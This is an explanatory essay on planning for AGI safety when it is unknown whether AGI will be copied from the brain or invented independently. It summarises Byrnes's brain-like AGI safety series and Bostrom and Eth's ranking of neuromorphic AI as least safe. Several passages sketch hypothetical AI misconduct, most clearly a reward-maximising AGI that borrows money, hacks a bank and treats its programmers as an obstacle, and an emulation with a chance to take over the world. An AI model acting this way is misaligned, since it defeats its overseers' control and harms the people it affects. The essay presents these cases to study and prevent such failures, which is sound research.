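# Planning for AGI safety without knowing whether AGI will be copied from the brain or invented independently

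## The routes to AGI and what planning for several of them means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can understand, plan and carry out the range of tasks that capable humans can, without a human keeping it on track. Developers could build it by working out how the human brain produces intelligence and writing the same methods as code, or by finding workable methods through AI research alone. Methods found through AI research alone might turn out to be the same as the brain's or look nothing like them. Safety researchers have to start before they know which of these will happen, and they disagree about how much the answer should change what they prepare.

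### What counts as AGI

Researchers have not settled on a definition of AGI. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they score systems using adapted versions of psychological tests for people. Ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and long-term memory storage, count for 10% each, and 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with zero for long-term memory storage. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has defined AGI more loosely as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task a human can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions as too closely tied to humans, whose cognition it does not regard as general, and favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

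Steven Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher, is less concerned with the boundary between AGI and lesser systems. He doesn't know exactly where it falls and doesn't mind. In the 2024 revision of *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, the first part of an online series, he describes AGI as an algorithm that can figure things out and get things done much as adult humans do, with the help of language, science and technology. "General" here does not mean universal, since no algorithm can solve every problem. People did not evolve a capacity for flying to the moon, but they got there by inventing what they needed.

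These definitions all concern what a system can do, so a system could meet any of them regardless of how it works inside or where its design came from.

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. Ethan Mollick, discussing a newer Anthropic model in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, limited his definition to intellectual work at a computer, and his answer was still only "almost". Hassabis expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, and counts continual learning, memory and consistency among the missing pieces. The systems in this dispute all grew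 out of large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train first to predict text and then adjust through feedback. If Huang and Brockman are right, the first AGI came from LLMs, and the uncertainty about routes now concerns its successors.

### The routes

The route is how the builders came by the design. The design is how the finished system learns, plans and gets its goals.

One route to AGI is to reverse engineer the brain. In a 2014 article for The Conversation, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that a full understanding of the brain is a very long way off, but that programmers might need only its basic computational principles, not the biological details. They already know some of these principles: the brain is a neural network, it learns by reinforcement (roughly, it repeats what brings reward), and it processes perception in a hierarchy of stages. Perhaps they need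 only a few more.

Independent invention means reaching a working design through AI research without taking it from neuroscience. Bostrom's article describes a mathematical approach, which starts from first principles and uses little or no biology, and a brute-force approach, which might use genetic algorithms to breed and select candidate programs on a huge scale. LLMs were mostly invented independently, although nerve cells originally inspired the artificial neural networks they are built on. Independent invention is convergent when it arrives at the same methods the brain uses.

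Most routes to AGI probably mix copying from the brain with independent invention. Byrnes imagines somebody in 1870 guessing whether future aircraft would resemble birds or airships. The Wright brothers borrowed a lot from large soaring birds, left out the flapping, used propellers as airships did, and added many ideas of their own. Researchers in neuroscience and AI also draw on each other's fields. Byrnes names several computational neuroscientists who openly want to invent AGI, including Dileep George, Randall O'Reilly and Jeff Hawkins, and observes that prominent AI researchers try to keep up with the neuroscience literature.

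Whole brain emulation means simulating one particular scanned brain in enough detail that the simulation behaves as that brain would. The Foresight Institute, which takes its definition from a 2008 report by Anders Sandberg, still regards it as a theoretical construct. In Bostrom's account, technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices, image the slices with microscopes and use software to map the neurons and their connections. They would combine this map, called a connectome, with models of how each type of neuron behaves and run the result on a very large computer. Robin Hanson, in *The Age of Em*, compares this to porting software. A programmer who makes a new machine imitate the old one can run the old program without rewriting it or understanding how it works. Emulation likewise would not require people to understand how the brain as a whole works, whereas that understanding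 is the goal of reverse engineering.

### Route and design

Either route could lead to either sort of design. Since nobody has built an undisputed AGI, most of the examples below are hypothetical.

| | Brain-like design | Design that is not brain-like |
|---|---|---|
| **Builders studied the brain** | Researchers work out how the cortex learns and write its methods as code. Hypothetical. | Researchers borrow the layered arrangement of the visual cortex and build planning and goals on unrelated lines. Hypothetical as AGI; narrower systems with such borrowings exist. |
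| **Builders invented independently** | A machine-learning team with no interest in neuroscience looks for an agent that plans better and arrives at the brain's main methods. Hypothetical. | AGI grows out of LLMs. LLMs exist; whether any of them is AGI is in dispute. |

A "brain-like" AGI, in Byrnes's sense of the term, works by the main methods behind human intelligence. His series, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, describes the brain as a combination of large-scale learning algorithms, for example in the cortex, and specific evolved reflexes, for example in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He calls the part that learns from scratch the learning subsystem and the part that supplies innate drives the steering subsystem. An AI's closest equivalent to the steering subsystem is its reward function, which scores outcomes as good or bad and so shapes what the system comes to want. Engineers could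 copy the brain's way of learning and attach a reward function they designed themselves. A brain-like AGI therefore need not want what people want, and by default, Byrnes expects its motivations to be radically nonhuman.

Some people would move LLMs from the lower right-hand cell one column to the left, because they think brains and today's machine learning work on basically the same principles. Byrnes answers that machine learning is a large family. He sees substantial overlap between safety work for brain-like AGI and safety work for actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning, but hardly any with safety work for LLM-like AGI. In actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning, one part of a system chooses actions, another estimates how well things are going, and the system plans with a learned model of the world.

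### Two ways of classifying AGI

Much of the literature classifies routes to AGI by how much they take from the brain, ranging from nothing to a full copy. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes synthetic AI, neuromorphic AI and whole brain emulation. Daniel Eth's *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) keeps the same three kinds but calls the first "de novo" AGI, meaning AGI built from the ground up. Eth defines each kind by what its builders do. For de novo AGI, programmers think up the algorithms. For neuromorphic AGI, researchers study the brain and adopt certain key features of its architecture. For emulation, they scan one person's brain and run the resulting model.

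This is a classification by route, up to a point. Bostrom defines neuromorphic AI as AI that mimics some aspects of the organisation of the cortex without enough fidelity to count as an emulation, and that is about resemblance as much as origin. When Eth comes to compare the safety of the three, he plots it against similarity to the human brain, which is a property of the design. He also places the simulation of a generic human brain, as opposed to a particular person's, somewhere between neuromorphic AGI and emulation. (Neuromorphic hardware is a different matter. Rager and Webster use the term for computing devices with brain-inspired features, and neuromorphic AI in Bostrom's sense could run on ordinary processors.)

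Byrnes divides AGI into brain-like AGI, "prosaic" AGI, which resembles today's most impressive deep neural networks, and everything else. He counts an AGI as brain-like whether its builders reverse-engineered the brain's tricks or reinvented them. In the 2024 text he supposed that such a system would "presumably (though not necessarily)" come from reverse engineering, but this is a forecast, not part of the definition. The boundary of the category is not sharp, because learning algorithms are already universal in machine learning and some current systems also have reinforcement learning, predictive learning or explicit planning. If neural networks turn out to lack something that intelligence needs, Byrnes expects somebody to add a component that supplies it, and he sees no point in arguing about whether the result is still prosaic.

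"Neuromorphic" and "brain-like" therefore do not cover the same systems. If programmers independently invented the brain's algorithms, Eth's definitions would class the result as de novo AGI, because the programmers conceived the algorithms themselves, while Byrnes would call it brain-like. A system that borrows the layout of the visual cortex and little else is neuromorphic for Bostrom, but prosaic or "other" for Byrnes. Both labels apply when builders learn the brain's main methods by studying it. Arguments about the two categories are easy to confuse, which matters because a warning about neuromorphic AI may rest on how little its builders understand what they have copied. That reasoning would not apply to people who had worked out the same design themselves.

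### Preparing for several outcomes

Contingency planning means preparing for several outcomes before anyone knows which will come. The alternative is to put all the work into the most likely one. Suppose a planner gives a 70% chance to AGI that grows out of LLMs and 30% to a brain-like AGI of another kind (the figures are only for illustration). If safety work on LLMs were useless for the other design, a planner who worked only on LLMs would have a 30% chance of having nothing ready. That work would be enough for both outcomes if all of it carried over. Most of the practical argument is about how much would carry over, and how much depth on the likelier outcome is worth giving up to start on the other.

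Byrnes thinks each of his three categories is likely enough to deserve preparation. He thinks AGI has a well over 50% chance of being brain-like enough for his own work to be very relevant, but adds that the exact probabilities hardly matter if people plan to research all three categories anyway. He is right about whether to cover a category at all, but the probabilities still matter for deciding how much work each one gets.

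He also grants that if prosaic AGI were, say, five years away, there would almost certainly be no need to think about brain-like AGI or any other programme. In 2024 he called this "an awfully big 'if'". The condition looks more likely to hold now that Hassabis talks of two or three years, although the pieces Hassabis finds missing could still come from methods that today's systems lack.

Planning starts before the outcome is clear because safety solutions take time to develop. Byrnes recalls that Enrico Fermi invented control rods before he began to build the first nuclear chain reaction. For AGI, Byrnes would like at least a vague solution ten years ahead, and preferably twenty. He grants that safety research gets easier once researchers know more about the system, and easier still once they have code to test. An early contingency plan has to work with broad features of a design, such as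 whether the system keeps learning in use and where its goals come from, because the details do not exist yet.

### Four ways the route could matter

Which route leads to AGI matters to a planner only if it affects the AGI's design, who controls it, when it arrives, or what people know by then.

The route to AGI would most directly affect its design. People who copy the brain may carry over features that an independent inventor would never think of or need. But they are unlikely to copy everything. Byrnes expects builders to leave out whatever they can to make the job easier, and much of the brain looks dispensable, since some people without a cerebellum, and others missing an entire hemisphere, have jobs. If builders on both routes reduce their systems to the same core, a planner can infer little about the design from the route.

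The route may also affect what the builders learn about human motives. Someone who worked out how the steering subsystem gives rise to compassion, for instance, could try to write an equivalent into an AGI's reward function. Independent inventors would lack that knowledge, even if their system's learning methods matched the brain's. Neuroscientists who had studied only the cortex would lack it too, so the benefit depends on which part of the brain the builders study.

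The routes could also differ in who builds AGI and how much warning there is. In Eth's analysis, de novo AGI needs computing hardware and AI research, while neuromorphic AGI needs hardware and neuroscience. Emulation needs more detailed neuroscience and, he argues, nanoscale probes that can record inside a living brain at a scale smaller than a cell. Slow progress on such probes would be visible for years, whereas a decisive idea about how the cortex learns might arrive in a single paper. Byrnes thinks that small companies can already get enough chips to match a human brain over a human lifetime, or will be able to within a decade, but that they lack the right algorithms. If so, a published account of the brain's methods could bring in many builders at once. Emulation might have the opposite effect. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Katja Grace's summary for a reading group, *Superintelligence*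 suggests that emulation would extend the leading project's lead and let it go on to develop AI with little disturbance from rivals.

Finally, the route to AGI affects which research is worth speeding up. Differential technology development, the policy of speeding up safer or protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, gives planners a reason to favour some lines of brain research over others. But research does not always lead where its sponsors intend, a problem Bostrom calls technology coupling. In his example, a push towards whole brain emulation might produce neuromorphic AI instead, because scientists would learn enough about the cortex to imitate it before they could copy a whole brain. Eth accepts this risk but thinks the two technologies can be partly decoupled, since neuromorphic AGI requires more conceptual understanding of the brain and emulation requires more knowledge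 of its details.

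## The view that the design matters and the route does not

Steven Byrnes thinks people preparing for brain-like AGI can ignore how its builders arrive at the design. The first part of his series, as revised in June 2026, covers code that does what human intelligence does, and for the same underlying reasons. He writes there that he doesn't care whether researchers copied the methods from the brain or reinvented them.

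This view follows from his account of the safety problem. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, the second part of the series, he writes that the most important question is whether an AGI is trying to do something its makers did not intend. What an AGI tries to do depends on how it learns, what it is rewarded for and what it experiences. Two teams that run identical code under identical conditions therefore face the same danger, even if only one of them studied the brain to develop it.

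The argument only covers designs that resemble the brain in the relevant ways. When a reader asked whether particular kinds of neural network would count as brain-like, Byrnes answered that most such details are too low-level to matter much for safety. He thought it mattered more whether a system learns from rewards or from labelled examples, and how it calculates those signals. The most important test, he wrote, is whether the algorithm does actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning, and if it doesn't, his work probably won't apply. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, he adds that brain-like AGI would still differ from every known algorithm.

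### The learning subsystem

In Byrnes's account, the learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, the hippocampus, the cerebellum and the striatum (a region beneath the cortex). He proposes that all of these "learn from scratch", meaning that their outputs are random early in life and become useful to the animal only as it learns. A deep neural network also learns from scratch, because its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) start out random. So does a new flash drive, because it holds no useful data until someone saves a file on it.

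In Byrnes's account, genes supply the rules by which connections change, the rules for turning what the brain has learned into outputs, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each region learns, so the brain is not a blank slate. Learning from scratch is also compatible with instinct. In his made-up example, a bird hatches with a sense of what a good song sounds like but doesn't know how to sing one. It learns by trial and error until it sings properly. Most people would rightly call the song innate, although the bird had to learn it.

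The safety problem starts with the learning subsystem's model of the world, which is a huge body of unlabelled information. Programmers who want an AGI to cure Alzheimer's disease cannot refer to "Alzheimer's disease" in the code that sets its goals, because they never put the concept into the system. The concept is somewhere in what the system has learned or, early in training, does not exist yet. Evolution had the same difficulty. A desire for many descendants would have been useful, but the genome does not specify which neurons will represent the idea of a descendant, so evolution relied on other desires.

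Researchers could try to find the concept by examining the trained system. Byrnes supports that work but doesn't want people to rely on it. A brain-like AGI might have millions of entries to examine, and it would keep changing them as it ran.

### The steering subsystem

The remaining tenth or less of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem. Genes largely fix its circuits, and it works from birth. In mice, for instance, a brainstem circuit detects an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often an approaching bird, and connects directly to a circuit for running away. Byrnes discusses this subsystem in *Two subsystems*, the third part of the series.

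The brain processes vision twice, once in the visual cortex and once in the superior colliculus, a brainstem structure. The neuroscientist David Linden cites this duplication as an example of clumsy design by evolution, but Byrnes thinks it is necessary. The visual cortex may eventually learn to recognise birds, but nothing determines in advance which of its neurons will do this, so genes cannot attach an escape reflex to them. The reflex needs a detector that is present at birth. Byrnes would also give an AGI two systems of this kind.

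For AGI, the steering subsystem is important because it sends reward signals to the learning subsystem. Squirrels and people both have a cortex that learns from scratch by roughly similar methods. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts in autumn, and a person's might reward high social status, so the two animals learn to do very different things. (Byrnes notes that this is oversimplified.) Similarly, the same machine-learning algorithm can become good at chess or Go, depending on its reward signal and data.

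But the steering subsystem has no built-in concept of debt, school grades or soy sauce. It can respond to them only if a signal from the learning subsystem indicates that they are present. Most of the components in Byrnes's model of decision-making exist to provide that signal.

### How the parts make a choice

A model of the world lets a reinforcement learner predict the result of an action without trying it. A child who has touched a hot stove will avoid touching it again, and with a model of the kitchen she can plan her movements so she doesn't brush against it.

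The actor proposes actions and the critic estimates how well they will turn out. The learner needs these estimates because rewards often arrive long after the decisions that led to them.

Byrnes gives an example in *Big picture of motivation*. A fish swimming home to its cave comes to a fork in a kelp forest. The left path leads to the cave, and the right path leads to a reef where the fish often feeds. The numbers below are invented, but the sequence is his.

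1. The fish's current thought is "I am swimming left to my cave", and the critic has given that thought a value of 4.
2. The sight of the other path brings up a new thought, "I am swimming right to the reef". Byrnes calls the part that produces thoughts the Thought Generator. It corresponds roughly to the cortex, and combines the actor with the model of the world.
3. The critic values the new thought at 6. In a brain, Byrnes supposes, hundreds or thousands of separate predictors assess each thought, for instance for how likely it is to lead to the taste of food. He calls the set of results a scorecard.
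4. The steering subsystem combines the scorecard with its own information about hunger, pain or a nearby predator, and produces a final value. It may leave the 6 as it is. If the fish can smell a predator, it may replace the 6 with −10.
5. If the 6 stands, the thought of the reef persists and starts to control the muscles, and the fish turns right. If the final value is below 4, the fish drops the idea, the thought of the cave returns, and it carries on to the left.

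Afterwards the critic learns from the result. In the simplest version it moves its estimate part of the way towards the reward that actually came:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate)

Suppose the reef turns out to be nearly bare, so the reward is 1, and the learning rate is 0.2. The estimate falls from 6 to 5. Two more poor trips lower it to 4.2 and then to about 3.6, which is below the value of the cave, so the fish goes home from then on. More elaborate critics also learn from their own later estimates, so an early decision gets credit for a reward that comes much later. This is called temporal difference learning, and Byrnes thinks the brain does something closely related.

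The override in step 4 matters for safety because the critic only learns to predict what Byrnes calls the ground truth, which the steering subsystem supplies. Byrnes cites an experiment on salt-deprived animals. On his reading, the critic predicted that something bad was about to happen, but the steering subsystem detected that salt was coming and treated that as good. If engineers gave the fish a steering subsystem that rewarded swimming in circles, the same actor, model and critic would make it very good at doing so.

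Byrnes warns that all this is his current view, not a consensus among neuroscientists. Some of it has experimental support. He cites a 2007 study in which Johnson and Redish recorded from neurons in the hippocampus of rats at a fork in a maze and found that the rats imagined the two paths one after the other. Other parts differ from standard reinforcement learning, in which reward depends only on the state of the world and the action taken. Byrnes thinks that in a brain it also depends on what the animal is thinking.

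### Why the motives may not be human

Programmers can put whatever they want in what *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* calls the "reward function slot" of an AGI's source code. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes sorts the candidates into drives that general intelligence requires, the other drives people have, and drives found in no animal.

He thinks intelligence probably requires curiosity. Without it, an agent that starts out knowing nothing has no reason to explore, and machine-learning researchers found that rewarding curiosity helped their programs beat Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult Atari game. Intelligence may also require a drive to pay attention to people and language, because a curious system without one could spend all its time finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds. Both drives may only be necessary early in training, since an experienced agent can learn that seeking information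 is useful.

Sympathy, guilt and a sense of fairness are human drives, like hunger and the fear of spiders. Byrnes argues that intelligence does not need these social drives, citing high-functioning sociopaths as evidence. They understand science, language and other people, and can carry out elaborate plans, but they don't seem to have the usual social instincts. He grants that they have some, since they are more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys. The evidence therefore shows that an intelligent mind can have very different social drives from most people's. It does not quite show that such a mind could develop with none, although Byrnes finds it very hard to believe that any of them is essential.

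Drives that no animal has are the easiest to write. Byrnes is sure that a machine-learning researcher told to build a money-making AI by reinforcement learning would reward increases in a bank balance. He thinks this would work until the system became clever enough to borrow money or hack into the bank's website, and it could come to treat its programmers as an obstacle. He doesn't think a kinder-sounding drive would solve this, because nobody knows how to code one that would reliably keep an AGI under control. For example, nobody knows how to implement a drive to do whatever the human supervisor wants.

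Byrnes expects that, by default, developers will work out the learning subsystem, add curiosity and whatever else competence requires, and fill in the rest of the reward function with something convenient. They would start trying to work out how altruism is built only once their AGIs were running. His case that a brain-like AGI could have inhuman motives is strong, because in his model the parts that provide competence can run with many different reward functions. Whether it would have such motives depends partly on how developers behave, and Byrnes wants to persuade them to change that.

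A critic might hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out that it ought to treat people well. Byrnes says that a senior funder of AI safety research once confidently told him that the desire to do so comes purely from reason. His counterexample is MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and plans with it. If its reward were fixed at zero, he writes, MuZero would produce random outputs forever and would not start fighting for justice. This is good evidence that learning and planning do not create aims by themselves, at least in programs like MuZero, but it is weaker evidence about a system that can think about ethics, which MuZero can't.

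Byrnes also cites rodent studies that found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting and sociability. He expects the same to hold for humans. If he is right, kindness comes from the same part of the brain as hunger, and an AGI copied from the cortex alone would lack it.

The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins also divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that supplies drives, but he reaches the opposite conclusion about the danger. In Byrnes's paraphrase, Hawkins argues that a cortex on its own has no goals and is as harmless as a map lying on a table, that troublesome drives such as greed come from older parts of the brain, and that he wants to copy only the cortex. Byrnes accepts most of this, but he objects that nobody plans to build only a cortex. An AGI also needs something to steer it, and Hawkins says little about what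 that should be.

None of this applies so directly to LLMs, which get most of their abilities by imitating human text.

### A threat to prepare for

Byrnes has made a career of studying the safety of brain-like AGI, and he expects that it will probably kill everyone, though people often assume he must be enthusiastic about it. In a passage he added in June 2026, he likens himself to someone who works on earthquake safety, who does not love earthquakes but expects them to come and wants people to be ready, rather than to someone who works on the safety of rocket engines, who probably loves rockets.

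This explains some of Byrnes's indifference to the route. He is not recommending that anyone copy the brain, so he does not need to show that copying is better than inventing. He may learn little from the route about how dangerous a finished design would be, but he still has preferences about which research people do. People can choose not to build an AGI, and in practice Byrnes does not treat its arrival as beyond human influence. He wishes that everyone would stop trying to work out the details of the brain's learning algorithms until safety research has made much more progress.

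Byrnes's estimate of well over 50% for sufficiently brain-like AGI includes systems whose builders never looked at a brain. He does not derive the figure from anything, and adds "But who knows, really." The forecast would also be hard to score. If an AGI grew out of LLMs but also had a critic, a learned model of the world and rewards that shaped its goals, observers might disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

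Byrnes thinks the brain's methods are within reach partly because builders need far less than a full understanding of the brain. The algorithm that trains a deep neural network is fairly simple, even though the trained network is very complicated. If the cortex works in a similar way, researchers only need its learning algorithm, and training will produce the complexity. The cortex's architecture could still be intricate, with 180 distinguishable areas by one count, but builders could copy much of it from published neuroscience. Byrnes concludes that the work might take five years or a hundred.

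### If the cortex does not learn from scratch

Much of this rests on the claim that the cortex starts out useless, which many scientists reject. Byrnes says that the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules, would probably strongly disagree with it, as would Joshua Tenenbaum, who works on computational models of thought. Other people describe evolution as a kind of pretraining, which leaves the newborn cortex like a neural network already trained for other tasks. Byrnes makes a different point about Tony Zador's 2019 critique of pure learning, complaining that it discusses how much animals learn and how much is innate without considering that the cortex and brainstem might differ completely in this respect.

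Part of Byrnes's reply is that his hypothesis leaves room for a lot of innate structure. The cortex could have 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places and still learn from scratch by his definition. A newborn can also have useful instincts, provided the brainstem or hypothalamus controls them. He cites Blumberg and Adolph's 2023 claim that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head and limbs at birth, and only slowly begins to control them over the first year and beyond. He admits that evidence from infants is hard to interpret. Scientists have argued for decades about whether newborns really imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, or just stick out their own at anything interesting, including flashing lights. By three months, an infant has also had about four million waking seconds in which to learn.

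He also argues from the idea that all parts of the cortex run roughly the same algorithm. An adult cortex handles vision, language and planning, and a single algorithm could only do all of these if it learned them from different data. The inference is reasonable, but the premise of a single algorithm is disputed.

His most specific evidence concerns granule cells, tiny neurons that seem to mix incoming signals in random combinations. An adult cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, and Byrnes doubts that a genome of less than a gigabyte could specify every connection. Researchers have found that genetically identical fruit flies have different wiring in a comparable structure. If the mixing is random, whatever receives the mixed signals has to learn what they mean. This supports learning from scratch in the cerebellum and hippocampus, but is weaker evidence for it in the cortex as a whole,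 because only some cortical areas have granule cells of this sort.

Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from having spent years trying to explain facts about psychology and neuroscience on the assumption that he is right, and finding that the explanations keep working out. That is a fair reason for him to continue, but it gives others less reason to be convinced, since someone with a different framework might find that theirs works too. He does have support from Randall O'Reilly, a computational neuroscientist who endorses the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* also praises Byrnes's division of the brain as a remarkable synthesis, though its writer was already receptive to the idea, having proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specific signals for training different parts of the cortex.

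If Byrnes is wrong and people are born with working modules in the cortex for recognising objects, faces or other minds, the argument about the reward function would still mostly hold, because knowing what a face is does not make anyone care about the person. Engineers could also build a system that learned from scratch even if no brain does, since they already start neural networks from random weights. Such a system would still have an unlabelled model of the world and a reward function that the engineers chose.

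Two parts of the argument would weaken. If "another person" were an innate concept in a known place, genes could attach sympathy to it directly, and engineers who copied the arrangement could do the same. That would give them a start on sympathy, which is more important than the ready-made concept of Alzheimer's disease they would still lack. Competence and motive might also be harder to separate than Byrnes suggests. If some concern for others were built into the modules that people use to understand each other, a team that copied those modules for their usefulness might also copy a little of the concern.

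In both cases the route would matter more. Builders who worked from the brain could copy innate structure that independent inventors would have to learn about or do without. Byrnes's view that the route does not matter is therefore safest if his neuroscience is right, because either group could plausibly find a simple general-purpose learning algorithm.

### What builders might learn on the way

Even if he is right about the cortex, people who study the brain may learn how the steering subsystem produces compassion, while independent inventors could build AGI without learning this. Two teams using the same learning algorithm could then build AGIs with very different goals.

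Byrnes could answer that the difference still lies in the design, because the reward function is part of it. That is true, but somebody planning years ahead has no finished design to inspect, though she may be able to see which kind of research is getting results. If reverse engineering the brain tends to produce knowledge of human drives, then the route is evidence about which reward functions the builders will be able to write.

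By Byrnes's own forecast, it would not be very good evidence. He expects even the people who reverse-engineer the brain to leave altruism until later, because they don't need it to get an AGI working. The circuits behind altruism may also turn out to be "a frightfully complicated mess". Byrnes describes Hawkins as a reverse engineer who concentrates on the cortex and has little interest in the rest of the brain.

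If neuroscientists had already published an account of how sympathy works, a team inventing AGI independently could also use it, provided their system learned in a similar enough way for the drive to function. But the neuroscience would have to be finished in time. An early success in machine learning could come before anyone has done that work, while a long effort to reverse-engineer the cortex would give people studying the hypothalamus more years to do it.

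## The view that AI loosely based on the brain is the most dangerous kind

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argues that neuromorphic AI, which borrows from the brain without copying any particular person's brain, is probably less safe than either synthetic AI or whole brain emulation. He means this on average, and grants that some synthetic designs would be less safe than some neuromorphic ones.

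Eth finds this reasoning sensible and restates it in terms of messiness. An AGI built from the ground up would be tidier than one partly copied from the brain, so engineers could more easily give it the values they chose. An emulation might be the messiest, but it would have compassion and other human values to the extent that the person emulated had them.

Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

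1. People can copy features of the brain without understanding how they work, whereas people who build an AI from the ground up usually have to understand it.
2. The less people understand a system, the harder it is to align, meaning to get it to pursue the goals they intend.
3. An emulation inherits the values of the person it copies, and a neuromorphic AI by default does not.
4. Human values make an emulation safer, by enough to outweigh its messiness.
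5. So neuromorphic AI is, on average, the least safe of the three.

The claims about understanding show only that neuromorphic AI is worse than synthetic AI, and the claims about values show only that it is worse than emulation. Someone could accept one comparison and reject the other.

Eth draws the argument as a graph, with similarity to the human brain along the bottom and expected safety up the side. Safety falls at first, because designs get messier, and then climbs steeply as designs become close enough to a brain to contain human values. The curve looks like a J, with neuromorphic AI at the lowest point. It illustrates the reasoning and isn't based on measurements. Eth also treats similarity as a single quantity, which Byrnes's division of the brain makes doubtful. A system with copied learning methods and an invented reward function might be about as similar to a brain as one with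 copied social drives and invented learning methods, but only the second would have much chance of sharing human values.

### Whether independent designs are easier to understand

Bostrom expects the builders of neuromorphic AI to cobble together pieces taken from biology, perhaps without a deep mathematical understanding of how the whole system works. The contrast with synthetic AI holds only if people understand synthetic AI better. LessWrong's wiki entry *Neuromorphic AI* says only that a design from scratch "may" allow good theoretical guarantees because it is cleaner.

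LLMs are mostly independent inventions, but they don't fit the contrast well. Their developers wrote the training procedure and can explain it, but that procedure set the billions of weights, and nobody can reliably work out from the weights what the model will do or give a theoretical guarantee of its behaviour. Bostrom only said that builders from the ground up "usually" need a good understanding, so a single exception would not refute him. But LLMs are the most successful family of independent designs so far, so a planner who wants to know what independent invention produces has to treat them as important evidence.

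Bostrom partly anticipated this. Earlier in the same chapter he warns that faster computers might encourage brute-force methods such as genetic algorithms, which require less understanding and, he suggests, could produce systems that are harder to control. Eth has a similar worry, and adds that mutation and selection could move a program's values far from where they started. LLM training also lets computing power substitute for understanding, though it is not a genetic algorithm. By Bostrom's reasoning, then, the danger comes from not understanding how a system works, and people who invent AGI independently can understand it as little as people who copy the brain.

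People who copy from the brain can also understand what they are copying. The reverse engineers Byrnes has in mind would understand the learning algorithm but not everything the system learned, which is roughly the position of LLM developers today.

The argument still holds for builders who copy a brain circuit because it works, without knowing why, but not for everyone who takes ideas from neuroscience. A team that copied blindly would understand neither its learning algorithm nor what the algorithm had learned, whereas LLM developers at least know what their training procedure rewards and can change it.

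### Whether values come with the copy

Bostrom's claim that a neuromorphic AI would not have human motives by default is better supported. Byrnes, who disagrees with him about how much the route to AGI matters, expects the same of brain-like AGI. Builders could still decide to copy the drives behind human kindness, so "by default" is a prediction about what they will do.

LLMs support Bostrom's ranking. They learn by imitating human writing and behave like humans in many ways, although people disagree about whether that amounts to having human values. If it does, even partly, then one kind of synthetic AI has some of the advantage that Bostrom and Eth attributed only to emulations. A neuromorphic AI that did not learn from human text would then rank below both LLMs and emulations, though for a different reason from the one Bostrom gave.

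Whether an emulation inherits its subject's values depends on how good the copy is. Bostrom thinks capturing what a person cares about might take a very accurate copy. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, his 2014 article for The Conversation, he expected a cruder emulation to come first and to yield a "distorted human-ish mind".

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one way this could happen. Researchers who cannot measure some of what neurons do may fill the gaps with machine learning, training the missing parts until the whole system performs well. Parts that work are much easier to find than parts that work as the human ones do. In the essay's example, an emulation behaves just like a human over 30 seconds but slowly diverges because the substitute parts learn in an inhuman way. The essay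 says a true emulation would greatly help humanity, but it objects to what researchers would produce before achieving one, since developers of other AI could use it.

If this is right, the upward part of Eth's curve is very steep and close to the end. A nearly complete copy could have most of a person's abilities without reliably having the person's values, which would make it closer in safety to neuromorphic AI than to the emulation its makers intended.

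### The appeal of emulation, and Bostrom's doubts

Anyone who accepts the ranking has a reason to be interested in emulation. Eth points out that the makers of a synthetic AGI would have to work out how to give it any chosen set of values and how to specify human values, such as fairness or happiness, in terms it could use. The makers of an emulation would not have to write any values down. Bostrom considers three supposed benefits of emulation and has doubts about all of them.

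The first supposed benefit is that people would understand an emulation's performance better than an AI's. Bostrom finds this plausible, since people have long experience of what human minds are good and bad at. But an emulation's owners would probably try to improve it, and people could not infer from their experience of ordinary minds how a mind would respond to having its memory enlarged or its neurons rearranged. Careful programmers might design an AI to be understandable both as it stands and as it changes, so Bostrom does not think an emulation would clearly be more predictable than such an AI, though it might be more predictable than a typical one.

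The second possible safety advantage of copying the brain is that the copy would inherit human values. But even a perfect copy of somebody's motives might not be very safe, because people can be selfish, cruel and untrustworthy. The people in charge would presumably choose someone of exceptional virtue to copy, but nobody has seen how a virtuous person behaves as software, with greatly enhanced intelligence and a chance to take over the world. Bostrom grants that an emulation would at least be more likely to want humanlike things than to care only about paperclips, and says that how reassuring this is depends on one's view of human nature.

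Eth is more optimistic. He argues that psychologists and psychiatrists already know something about detecting antisocial tendencies, so they could screen an emulation more easily than a synthetic AGI. He also thinks small errors in an emulation might do little harm, because brains are resilient to small disturbances.

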